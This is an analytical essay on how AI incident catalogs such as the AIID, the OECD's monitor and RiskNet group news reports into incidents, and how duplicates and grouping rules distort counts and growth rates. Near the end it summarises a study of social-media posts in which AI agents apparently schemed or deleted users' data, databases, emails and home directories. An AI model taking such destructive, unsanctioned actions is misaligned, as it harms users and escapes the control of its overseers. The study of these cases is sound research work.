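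Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Thirteen have Kosovo in their titles, and the other two are about AI-generated images of Kosovo politicians. Fourteen are political, and they make up more than half of the 25 entries in Atherton's category for influence operations. The other is about a fake medical advertisement that imitated the public broadcaster. Six date from August to December 2025, and nine from the weeks before the election of 7 June 2026.

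A single entry for the whole group would be hard to justify under the guide. One set of videos showed voters arriving at an airport to support Albin Kurti, the leader of the Vetëvendosje party, and another showed voters arriving to oppose him. The two sets probably didn't belong to one operation with a common objective, and the medical scam was unrelated to both. The titles also don't name the tools that produced the videos, so there is little basis for treating them as variants.

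An analyst counting episodes of election manipulation might still group the fifteen entries, for example into one for each year's political material and one for the scam. An editor could also keep all fifteen and add an entry for each year's campaign that a source described as a single operation. The table compares these choices with the previous quarter's 109 entries.

| How the Kosovo material counts | Kosovo entries | Batch total | Change from 109 |
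|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything as one campaign | 1 | 134 | +23% |
| One entry per year of political material, plus the scam | 3 | 136 | +25% |
| As the AIID published it | 15 | 148 | +36% |
| As published, plus one campaign entry per year | 17 | 150 | +38% |

The growth rate ranges from 23% to 38%, although the events in Kosovo are the same in each case. The quarter before the one with 109 entries had 108, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, so even the lowest rate in the table would look like a sudden acceleration. The count could also have been higher than fifteen, because ten of the fifteen titles refer to several videos or images, which means the editors had already grouped a good deal of material before numbering it.

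An ordinary reader would call entries 1477 and 1478 in the AI Incident Database near-duplicates. According to *Incident 1477*, scammers used an AI-generated or altered picture of a missing German Shepherd puppy on an operating table to convince a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, that it needed emergency surgery. In Incident 1478, a caller told a family in Deltona, Florida, that their missing beagle mix needed a $2,800 operation. The owner checked the address of the supposed clinic, became suspicious and sent no money.

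The two cases involve different dogs, families and cities, so neither entry is a duplicate. The causes and harms are similar enough for a variant, but the AI Incident Database lists the system in the first case as "unknown image generator technology". Without a known system, the guide favors two linked entries, which is what the editors created. If investigators later found that both scammers had used the same image generator, the second case could become a variant and the total could fall by one, even though the harm to the families would be the same.

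The second scam also shows why matching is difficult. Atherton's list dates it 12 April 2026, but a news report attached to the entry says the family got the call on 12 March. The report's headline puts the demand at $2,700. A program that required identical dates and amounts might not match two accounts of the same call.

Entries 1567 and 1568 cover two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago. One belonged to Serve Robotics and the other to Coco, so the crashes don't meet the same-system condition and get separate entries. If both had been Serve robots that failed to detect glass, the second crash would probably have qualified as a variant. A company that has the same accident twice may therefore add only one entry, the same number as a company that has it once. This is a serious problem for comparing companies' safety records, because the rule can hide the failures that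 a company keeps repeating.

In practice, editors may often use their discretion to avoid this result. Three other entries in the batch concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before attacks between March and May 2025: a mass shooting at Florida State University, a school stabbing in Finland and an attempted stabbing at a police station in Israel. They involved the same product and arguably had similar causes and harms, yet each has its own number. The exception for different actors and locations covers them, and it would cover most events that make the news, since nearly all of those happen to different people in different places. The variant rule probably matters more for repeated chatbot errors that newspapers don't report.

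### Cautions for researchers

Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID is weakest when researchers treat it as "a complete statistical census". They say its entries probably lean toward rich countries, well-known companies, dramatic events and stories covered in English. A country with no entries may still have had many incidents. The guide tells researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain the gaps in coverage.

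They also explain that a company can have a high count because it sells many products or because editors tag it often. If editors merge two records for the same company, its count can jump even though nothing new has happened, so researchers should note the date of the data they used. This advice is much more careful than McGregor's own description of the database earlier that year as the world's standard measure of AI harms.

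The section for researchers covers missing events at length but doesn't warn that a campaign and one of its parts may both have entries, or that many similar events may be filed under one incident number as variants. A researcher who reads only those pages wouldn't learn why the entries counted in the total vary in scope. The links that editors make between related incidents could help, because an analyst could use them to count the same data with and without grouping.

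### How far editors follow the rules

Written rules are evidence of policy, but finding out how often editors follow them requires examining the entries. So far there is little evidence on this.

Editors do seem to attach articles to existing incidents. The October 2024 data that Russo and colleagues used contained 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or 4.7 for each. If editors had opened a new entry for every article, the figure would have been close to one. Between then and mid-May 2026, the database added roughly 2,400 reports and 650 incidents, or about 3.6 reports for each new incident. More duplicates could explain the lower ratio, since they would divide the same articles among more entries. But newer incidents have also had less time to collect articles, and searches of local news, like the one in Kosovo, turn up events that few outlets covered.

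Mengesha and colleagues judge that the OECD's monitor contains many more duplicates than the AIID. They credit the AIID's editors with precise filtering for separate incidents but note that some titles cover a cluster of events. McGregor is one of the paper's authors, so this assessment isn't fully independent. Even so, in the paper's recount of entries on chatbots and self-harm, three of the AIID's twelve matches for 2025 were composite narratives. The researchers reported no duplicates among the twelve, but that sample is far too small to give a duplication rate for the whole database.

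The most direct measure would be the number of incident entries that editors have merged or retired, but neither the guide nor Russo and colleagues give it. The page for the project's code, AI Incident Database's *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, describes a public interface for querying the data but doesn't include the number either. No published audit seems to exist. An outsider could probably produce one, because the AIID releases dated copies of its data and records where each retired incident number redirects. Comparing successive copies would show which entries disappeared and roughly when.

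The figures available so far give only a rough idea of how many entries the AIID has retired. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, and the highest number issued by the end of April was 1470. If both figures described the same day, about ten numbers, or less than 1%, would be missing. But the paper doesn't give the exact date of its count, and the AIID was adding about eleven entries a week by early summer, so the true gap could be zero or several dozen. Even an exact figure would be ambiguous, because few retired entries could mean that editors rarely create duplicates or rarely find them.

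## What happens when an automated news monitor is recounted by hand

An AIID editor who receives a late article about an old lawsuit can look up the case and attach the article to the existing entry. In the OECD's monitor, software makes that decision for a much larger stream of news. Event Registry, the news service that supplies the monitor, processes more than 150,000 articles a day. When researchers checked the monitor's entries on chatbots and self-harm, they found only four individual cases among 85 entries.

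### From a news article to an entry

The OECD describes a procedure that runs once a day, in five steps:

1. Event Registry groups articles that report the same happening into a cluster. It passes on the clusters that it has tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, using a short summary of each. A small model (GPT-4o mini) discards whatever seems unrelated, and a larger one (GPT-4o) checks the rest.
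3. The models then classify every article in the cluster separately, this time from its own text, and the cluster takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, a supposed incident becomes a hazard. If none describes an incident or a hazard, the monitor drops the cluster.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, with preference for the outlets that rank highest in their own countries.
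5. Software compares the new summary with those of existing entries and picks the ten closest. The model decides whether the new item belongs with any of them, and if it doesn't, the monitor creates a new entry.

Only the first and last steps can prevent duplicates. The second and third test whether a story describes harm from AI, but not whether the harm is new, so an article that retells an old case can pass as an incident.

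The final comparison has weaknesses too. The model writes each summary when the entry joins the monitor, so an old entry's summary describes the story as it stood then. A report of a legal settlement may not look much like a report of the death that led to the lawsuit. On a heavily covered subject, the ten closest summaries could also all belong to other stories, which would leave the right entry out of the comparison. The OECD gives no error rate for this step.

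The biggest problem is that the monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after Event Registry first registers the story. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, and it warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The final comparison could catch them, since the OECD mentions no age limit for the entries it searches, but the warning implies that it often doesn't.

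The four-day limit looks like a side effect of building the monitor for speed. The OECD discloses it on the methodology page, which would be odd if it wanted to inflate the total. The limit therefore supports the explanation that duplicates come from the routine handling of reports, although a wish for a large total could still affect how urgently anyone fixes the problem.

The OECD also gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor adds each day. It reports in one place that about 1,000 clusters a day yield around 10, and in another that the monitor detects 30 a day on average. Those rates would add about 3,650 and 10,950 entries a year, respectively. The higher figure fits recent growth better. The total rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,533 at the start of December, or roughly 33 a day, though some of those entries may be for older events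 that the OECD was still processing.

### A lawsuit that keeps returning to the news

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with the family. The lawsuit was in the news on and off for more than fourteen months, but a four-day window starting when Garcia sued would have closed before the end of October 2024.

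The AI Incident Database has one main entry for the case, number 826, with 38 reports. When *The New York Times* covered the settlement, the database's editors attached the article to that entry (AI Incident Database, *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death*, 2026).

At least two of the OECD's entries seem to be about the same death. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) names Setzer and is dated 6 November 2024, fifteen days after the lawsuit began. OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), dated 1 May 2025, describes an unnamed 14-year-old boy from Florida whose suicidal thoughts a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged. The news that day was that members of Congress wanted stricter rules for app stores. But the monitor's stated reason for labeling it an incident is that the article describes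 actual harm, so retelling the boy's story was apparently enough.

Other entries mix particular cases with general warnings. OECD's *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) covers chatbots that impersonated celebrities, and it mentions "at least one suicide" without saying whose. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) combines a Texas mother's lawsuit with a report on the spread of harmful chatbots. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for what appears to be the same Texas case and refers readers to entry 826 for the Florida one.

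Human editing doesn't remove all overlap. *Sewell Setzer III*, an AI Incident Database page listing the entries in which he was harmed, also includes entry 951, which has two reports. That entry may cover a broader story that includes his death, since its title refers to Character.AI chatbots in the plural.

Late duplicates can also create a false trend. The OECD dates its entries by when the news coverage appeared, so a death in February 2024 has one entry in 2024 and apparently another in 2025. If a new kind of harm caused ten deaths every year, and each death were covered again the following year and got a second entry, the catalog would show ten entries in the first year and twenty in each later year, even though the annual number of deaths stayed the same.

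In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) measured how far catalog dates can lag behind the harm. They combined entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor to compare AI incidents with companies' financial filings. Where they knew both dates, the catalog's date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after in a quarter of cases. A count by catalog date therefore puts many events in the wrong year, though these lags don't show how long news coverage lasts.

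### The recount of chatbot self-harm entries

Mengesha and colleagues began by asking how many conversations there are each year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

The OECD's monitor doesn't allow bulk downloads, so the team used its website, which exports up to 100 results at a time, and joined several exports together. They limited the search to incidents in the United States that involved chatbots or content generation and that resulted in death, physical injury or psychological harm. They report that a language model then found eight entries that fully matched the question for 2024 and 77 for 2025. (Elsewhere they say they used their model only on the AIID, so it isn't clear who or what made this first selection.)

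Most of these entries either concerned actual self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or were composite narratives about how chatbots tend to respond to people in distress. After the team removed the composite narratives and merged the duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024, a suicide, and three remained for 2025. The 2025 cases involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, and the team counted four harms in them.

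The raw entries grew from 8 to 77, a factor of about 9.6, while the individual cases grew by a factor of three. Someone who relied on the raw figures would have concluded that this kind of harm had become almost ten times as common in a year. Ordinary users of the monitor can easily make this mistake. When the OECD launched the first version, it said the site would show the number of incidents for a search term and their percentage growth over time.

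The clean-up removed 81 of the 85 entries, or 95%, but that isn't a duplication rate. The team gives one result for both operations and doesn't say how many entries were duplicates and how many were composite narratives. Entries per event could therefore be almost anything:

| What the removed entries were | Entries per event, 2024 | Entries per event, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All composite narratives | 1.0 | 1.0 |
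| Half composite narratives, half duplicates | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| All duplicates | 8.0 | 25.7 |

The top row is unlikely, because Mengesha and colleagues say that the monitor has many more duplicates than the AIID. The bottom row is impossible, because they also found composite narratives. The recount can't narrow the range much further. It shows that the number of entries was a very poor guide to the number of cases, but not how much of the error came from duplication.

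The counts are also so small that a single missed death in 2024, which had only one case, would cut the growth from threefold to 1.5-fold. Mengesha and colleagues programmed their own tool to report no trend when either period has fewer than three matches, and by that standard, one case against three is too little evidence. It is safer to conclude that the raw 9.6-fold growth was badly inflated than to replace it with a firm estimate of threefold growth.

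Chatbot cases are also an unusual subject. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths produce repeated hearings, political speeches and long features, and each can bring the same case back after the four days are over. When the same team searched the monitor for AI-enabled cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial firms, it found only three matches in one year and four in the next. The team doesn't report cleaning up those entries, but there were clearly far fewer of them than for chatbots. A recount of robotaxi crashes or wrongful arrests might find far less repetition than the chatbot recount did.

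### One entry can stand for one case or thousands

The team searched the AIID using the same question and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composite narratives: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

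The team's model also estimated how many harms each entry represented. For 2024 the total was two. For 2025 it was between 10,014 and 110,025, and nearly all of these came from the OpenAI statement and the survey of chatbot characters. The choice of what to count therefore matters even more than duplication does:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OECD: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
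| OECD: individual cases after the clean-up | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID: individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |

The largest figures are the least reliable. A person who shows signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation hasn't necessarily received a harmful reply, so the OpenAI statement is not direct evidence on the team's question. By default, the model also received only an entry's title, description and the names of those involved, not the news articles.

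The model selected relevant entries well. On the chatbot question, its average agreement with four human raters was 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.68 among the raters. But the team tested only one model, once, and suspects that one rater may have seen the model's answers. The test also didn't cover the harder judgment of whether two entries describe the same case.

The two catalogs agree much better when only individual cases are counted, since both then show a threefold increase. This could be a coincidence because there are so few cases. The catalogs also share many of their sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

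The cleaned figures also suggest that the OECD's monitor missed cases. It had 85 matching entries for the two years, compared with the AIID's 14, but only four individual cases, compared with the AIID's eight. Differences between the searches may explain some of the gap, since the AIID figure includes people who had suicidal thoughts without harming themselves and the OECD search used extra filters. Even so, the monitor seems to have listed a few well-known cases repeatedly while missing others that volunteers had found. Its entry count for this subject is therefore higher than the number of cases it recorded, but probably lower than the number that occurred.

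### Evidence from larger samples

Other researchers have used many more of the OECD's entries, but their results don't isolate duplicates either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to AI incidents, used 7,027 entries from the monitor and 2,678 from the AIID and AIAAIC. It warns that a catalog "may occasionally list the same event twice". "Occasionally" may be accurate for the monitor as a whole, but it would seriously understate how often the chatbot entries from 2025 repeat events.

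Allmendinger and colleagues did more to clean the data. They used a language model to screen the OECD's entries again and dropped those that described no actual harm or in which AI played no part. They then grouped the remaining records with those from the other two catalogs and treated later lawsuits, fines and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone.

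The monitor's own total was about 17,048 in mid-September, roughly a week after the team collected its data, so the recount kept only a little over a third of that number. Most of the difference probably comes from causes other than duplicates. Earlier in the year, more than a third of the monitor's entries were hazards, which the screening removed. The team also credited OECD entries that matched incidents in the AIID or AIAAIC to those catalogs. The drop to 6,129 therefore shows the effect of a stricter definition, and duplicates account for an unknown part of the reduction.

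Some duplicates probably remain among the 6,129. The team told its model to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". It also looked for matches mainly among records dated within 45 days of each other. That window is much longer than the OECD's four days, but the two entries that seem to describe Setzer's death are almost six months apart.

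### The gap in labor incidents

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined whether the OECD's monitor and the AIID could help policymakers understand the risks that AI poses to workers. The monitor returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports, while the AIID returned 57 incidents with 533 reports. This difference does not by itself show that the monitor listed every incident about ten times.

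Differences in scope make that reading unsafe. Ledford searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 that the software had tagged as affecting workers. The AIID had no such tag, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, from any year, and searched their articles for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", which produced 126 incidents. Ledford then read the matching articles and kept only the incidents in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work.

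That test excluded speculation about the future, but the OECD search included it. The monitor marked 35% of its 600 worker incidents as future threats. Removing them would leave about 390, still nearly seven times the AIID figure. Even then, the two counts would differ in scope, because the OECD's tag covered people who build AI systems as well as people whose jobs those systems change, while Ledford's selection from the AIID left out hiring, firing and leadership disputes inside AI companies.

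The OECD's tags were also unreliable when Ledford collected the data in August 2024, before the OECD changed its method that November. *Event Registry data*, an OECD note on the older system, reports that when the software named a group as harmed, it was right 69% of the time, and that it found 66% of the groups it should have found. These are averages for all groups, so the rates for workers may have been better or worse. Still, many of the 600 incidents may not have affected workers, and the search probably missed others that did.

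The number of reports per entry doesn't settle whether the monitor split single stories into several entries. The OECD's entries had about 11.2 reports each and the AIID's about 9.4. Splitting would lower the OECD's figure, but Event Registry collects articles from far more outlets than the AIID's volunteers can read, so the monitor could split a story several times and still have plenty of reports for each part.

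To measure duplication, someone would have to take the AIID's labor incidents from the same country and period and count the OECD entries about each one. Ledford didn't attempt this, but recommends that researchers study how different catalogs group the same news reports into incidents.

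## How matching algorithms change the number of incidents

Software that groups news reports into incidents uses record linkage, the process of finding records that refer to the same thing. Statisticians developed the methods to match people across files that spelled their names differently. News reports are harder to match because they have no fixed fields and events have no agreed boundaries.

The largest published attempt to group reports of AI incidents is RiskNet, a dataset from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 683 million news items and other records, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 264,776 reports of specific events. Their software grouped these into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 reports each. That is nearly four times the 14,530 incidents and hazards that Mengesha and colleagues counted in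 the OECD's monitor in spring 2026, and about 37 times the 1,460 incidents they counted in the AIID. RiskNet's total depends heavily on how the software merges reports. It searches for possible matches, scores each pair and then forms groups.

### Searching for possible matches

Comparing every report with every other would take about 35 billion comparisons, so the software first looks for likely candidates. Like the AIID's matching tool, it converts each report into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and reports on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, agree:

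**cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so the similarity depends only on their directions. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

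Embeddings can match reports of the same incident even when journalists use different words. In Russo and colleagues' test on AIID reports, a standard method based on shared words put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 58% of the time, compared with 98% for the best embedding model. Some of that gap is probably because the team had tuned the embedding model on AIID data.

Zhang and colleagues search twice for each report. One search uses the full text, and the other uses a structured summary of who was involved, which AI system they used, what happened and why. Each search returns the 150 closest reports, so a report can have up to 300 candidate matches. The OECD's monitor checks only the ten closest entries. If neither search returns one report as a candidate for another, the software never compares the two, even if a human reader would easily see that they match.

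### Scoring a pair

Similar reports may still describe different events, like the two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter showed how to weigh the evidence for and against a match. For each field, such as the date, they used two probabilities. The probability that the field agrees when two records describe the same thing is m, and the probability that it agrees by chance when they don't is u. Agreement on the field adds a weight of

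**log(m / u)**

and disagreement adds log((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is normally negative. Agreement on an exact date counts for a lot because it seldom happens by chance. Agreement on a company counts for less if that company is often in the news. The table gives invented values for reports of robot crashes, with logarithms to base 2.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
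|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Date | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Place | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| Company | 0.90 | 0.20 | +2.2 | −3.0 |

If all three fields agree, the weights add up to 12.9, which means this pattern is about 7,700 times as common among pairs that describe the same crash as among pairs that don't. The two Chicago crashes agree on place but differ in date and company, so their total is −2.1, which is modest evidence that they are separate events.

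A high total weight can be misleading when true matches are rare. If only one pair in 10,000 describes the same crash, agreement on three fields raises the probability of a match to only about 43%. Searching for candidates first helps because it discards most of the pairs that are unlikely to match. Adding the weights is also valid only if the fields are independent, which is doubtful here. A delivery company may operate in only a few cities, so agreement on both company and city is weaker evidence than the sum of their weights implies.

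Fellegi and Sunter set two cutoffs. Pairs above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one don't, and a person checks those in between. RiskNet's software has a single cutoff and no such check. A neural network trained on pairs from the AIID and AIAAIC estimates the probability that two reports describe the same incident, and the software links them if the estimate reaches 0.20.

The network compares 17 fields, including the main actor, the AI system, the cause and the type of harm. It doesn't directly compare date or place, although the software extracts both when it can. Either may still appear in the field that describes what happened, but the lack of a direct comparison probably makes the software more likely to mistake two similar crashes in different weeks for the same incident.

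### Turning pairs into incidents

Scores for pairs of reports don't determine the number of incidents, because they can contradict each other. Suppose report A describes a man who lost money on a chatbot's advice, report C describes a woman who lost money on the same chatbot's advice, and report B covers their joint lawsuit. The software links A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

If report A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the number of incidents depends on the grouping rule. One rule groups all reports that are connected through others, so A, B and C form one incident. The complete-link rule that Zhang and colleagues chose requires every pair in a group to match, so B can join A or C but not both, and the result is two incidents. Which incident includes B may depend on the order in which the software processes the reports.

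Chaining undercounts if A and C describe separate losses. But they could be two accounts of a single loss that the scorer failed to link, perhaps because one was published a year after the other, and then the complete-link rule overcounts.

| What really happened | Correct count | Chaining | Complete link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two losses, and B covers both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One loss, and the scorer missed the link between A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

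In a large collection, chaining can merge many unrelated reports. A single mistaken link joins all the reports on one side of it to all those on the other, and each further mistake joins larger groups. When Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in preliminary experiments, it produced one cluster of more than 260,000 reports. If they used the same 264,776 reports as in the final version, fewer than 4,800 fell outside that cluster. Even if each of those had been a separate incident, the total would have been less than a tenth of the 54,386 incidents that the team published.

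*VL-Dedup* (2026), a method for removing duplicates from collections of captioned images, compromises between the two rules by letting links chain together but limiting the size of each cluster. It starts with the most probable link and works down, skipping any link that would make a cluster too large. This limits the damage from a mistake but would suit news poorly, because a famous incident can have hundreds of genuine reports. A low limit would split the best-known incidents into several entries, and a high one would let many small incidents merge.

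### The test on known incidents

Zhang and colleagues tested their software on reports that editors had already grouped into 351 incidents. The software divided these reports into 476 clusters, overcounting the incidents by 36%.

The scores for individual pairs help to explain this. The software found 82.2% of the pairs that described the same incident (its recall), but 50.6% of the pairs it linked were correct matches (its precision). Across the 244,489 pairs in the test, these rates imply about 7,600 correct links, 7,400 mistaken ones and 1,600 missed ones. The software classified 96.3% of all pairs correctly, but a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 96.2%, because so few of the pairs matched. The test was also hard by design, since the search had ranked the non-matching pairs as very similar.

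With so many mistaken links, the team had good reason to avoid chaining. The complete-link rule blocks many of these mistakes, because a report that resembles one member of a group by accident is unlikely to match all the others. But a single missed link can also keep a report out of the group where it belongs. Five reports of the same event form ten pairs. If the software found each link with a probability of 0.822, independently of the others, it would find all ten only about 14% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so the actual rate is probably higher, but the software still has more chances to miss a link in a larger group. The rule therefore tends to produce too many incidents.

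The 36% overcount is a net figure. The software split some incidents into several, but it probably also merged some separate ones, since one mistaken link is enough to group two unrelated reports. Each merger lowers the total and offsets part of the overcount from splitting.

The team mainly measured quality with a cluster F1 score, which came to 0.895 out of 1. To calculate it, they paired each known incident with a different cluster, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall fit, and scored how well the reports in each pair overlapped. This method penalizes overcounting only lightly. If the software splits an incident with ten reports into a cluster of nine and a cluster of one, the count doubles, but the larger cluster still scores 0.95 because it is missing only one report. A score of 0.895 therefore means that most reports were grouped correctly, but the 36% figure is a better guide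 to how many incidents there were.

Zhang and colleagues tell users that "a small number of clusters" may still be split too finely or not merged when they should be, but this is hard to reconcile with their own test.

### Why the overcount can't be applied to the whole dataset

Dividing 54,386 by 1.36 gives about 40,000 incidents. The test set differs from the full collection in several ways, so the correct total could be different.

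About two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a licensed collection of Chinese news, and most of the rest from an archive of English-language web news. The AIID and AIAAIC, which supplied the test incidents and the training examples, account for only about 6,100 of the 264,776 reports. The software may do better or worse on reports from outlets that copy one another or give fewer details.

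The algorithm also has to distinguish each report in the full collection from reports of tens of thousands of other incidents, compared with 350 in the test. More reports will look alike by chance, which should lead to more mistaken mergers and a lower incident count.

Very large stories could raise the count if the matching algorithm splits them into several incidents. The team limited each search to 150 candidates partly because even large incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 or 50 reports, but newspapers around the world can publish far more than that about one event. RiskNet's largest cluster has 151 reports, exactly one report plus 150 candidates, which suggests that the limit may have split the biggest stories. This could be a coincidence, since the two searches together can return up to 300 candidates. But if the limit did split stories, the test on smaller incidents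 probably wouldn't have revealed it.

The earlier screening step also introduces errors. In a separate trial on 2,000 articles, about one in ten of the reports that the software classified as specific events were something else, such as general discussion of AI risk, and each of these can become a false incident. The software also missed about 24% of the genuine event reports, so any event that appeared only in those is absent from the dataset. The total of 40,000 could therefore be too high or too low.

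Nearly 30% of the clusters, or 16,197, contain only one report. Many are probably obscure events that one outlet covered, but others may be reports that belong in another cluster. To estimate the duplication rate, someone would have to randomly sample clusters from the full dataset and look for others about the same events. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a check.

### Whose idea of one incident

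The test also depends on what editors count as one incident. Zhang and colleagues took their reference groups from the AIID and AIAAIC, after merging the entries the two catalogs shared. They found the overlaps with embeddings and then reviewed them by hand. The final reference collection has 1,752 incidents with 6,124 reports, including the 351 in the test.

If AIID editors and the RiskNet team both overlooked a duplicate, the reference collection counts one incident as two, and software that correctly merged the entries would be marked wrong. Software would also be marked wrong for merging an AIID entry on a disinformation campaign with one on a deepfake within it, because the editors keep such entries separate on purpose. The training examples came from the same catalogs, so the scorer also learned these habits, including the AIID's practice of filing a later lawsuit with the original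 harm. The 36% therefore measures disagreement with editors, and it would change if they adopted a different rule.

Editors have no accepted standard that could replace their judgment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. It raises the same questions about harm from one model that is spread across many people or separate deployments. A better algorithm can apply a chosen rule more consistently, but it can't determine which rule is right.

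### Smaller collections and human review

When there are fewer reports, people can check the groups that the software produces. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X that seemed to show AI systems scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers didn't intend) or behaving in related ways. It started with 895 posts that had passed a credibility test and ended with 698 incidents.

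Their software first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 clusters. It then merged clusters that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and their texts were at least slightly similar. This reduced the number to 690. Because the second step could link clusters in a chain, it repeated RiskNet's problem on a small scale. It merged six posts about Claude deleting six different users' data into one incident, even though they spanned 67 days, because each link in the chain met the 60-day limit.

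A review of every group with three or more posts raised the incident total from 690 to 698. The reviewers separated the six Claude cases, merged two groups about the same AI agent and split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool. The Replit split seems to have gone too far. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of one company database, two concern the loss of one codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several AI agents, but the final count includes all five as separate incidents. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

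The error is tiny compared with the benefit of merging. One story, about an AI agent that deleted a user's emails, had 112 posts. Merging them into one incident accounts for 111 of the 197 entries the procedure removed. Duplication in this collection was therefore concentrated in a few viral stories, and the average of 1.28 posts per incident doesn't describe a typical incident well.

Allmendinger and colleagues gave more weight to human decisions when they combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Their software joined records that cited the same article or AIID number, and a language model then sorted the remaining candidates into groups. At this stage, the model could not merge two entries that human editors had created. The team checked those pairs separately. If the model judged a pair to be the same, the team ran the check twice more without giving the model its first answer,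 and the entries could merge only if two of the three runs agreed. This makes it less likely that separate events are merged by mistake, but it also makes duplicates in the AIID and AIAAIC harder to remove than those in the OECD's data.

Both this study and the one on scheming used time limits to avoid grouping separate but similar events. These limits work poorly for incidents that stay in the news, as Sewell Setzer's death did. A longer window catches more late reports but also lets in more unrelated events. In the scheming study, reviewers treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign that a group mixed different events, yet they counted 11 posts made over 90 days as one case, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory.

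*When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled entries from the same three catalogs without merging the duplicates between them. An exact count mattered less because the study was about responses to incidents. But an incident in all three catalogs could count three times in the results. Such incidents are likely to be the famous ones, so the shares of lawsuits and public apologies could be too high.

### What older registries give their users

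Registries of drug side effects and vehicle crashes have dealt with duplicate reports for years. They have an advantage over news-based catalogs because people submit reports on forms with fields for the date, the product and other details.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and drug companies. The public files of its Adverse Event Reporting System number each case and each version of it, so a researcher can keep only the latest version. But if a patient and a drug company report the same reaction separately, the two reports may have different case numbers, and a researcher has to compare details such as age, sex, drug and date to identify the duplicate.

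Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A vehicle's maker and its operator may both have to report the same crash, and either may later send an update. The agency's public data include a field called "Same Incident ID" that connects these reports. Counting every row would overstate the number of crashes, and counting distinct IDs instead can avoid most of that error without a matching algorithm.

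RiskNet also gives each report an incident number, but researchers must apply for access to the full dataset. An incident number records only the result of one merging rule. If the team also published the score for each pair of reports, other researchers could see how much the number of incidents changes under a looser or stricter rule.

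## What CVE records show about duplicates and disputes

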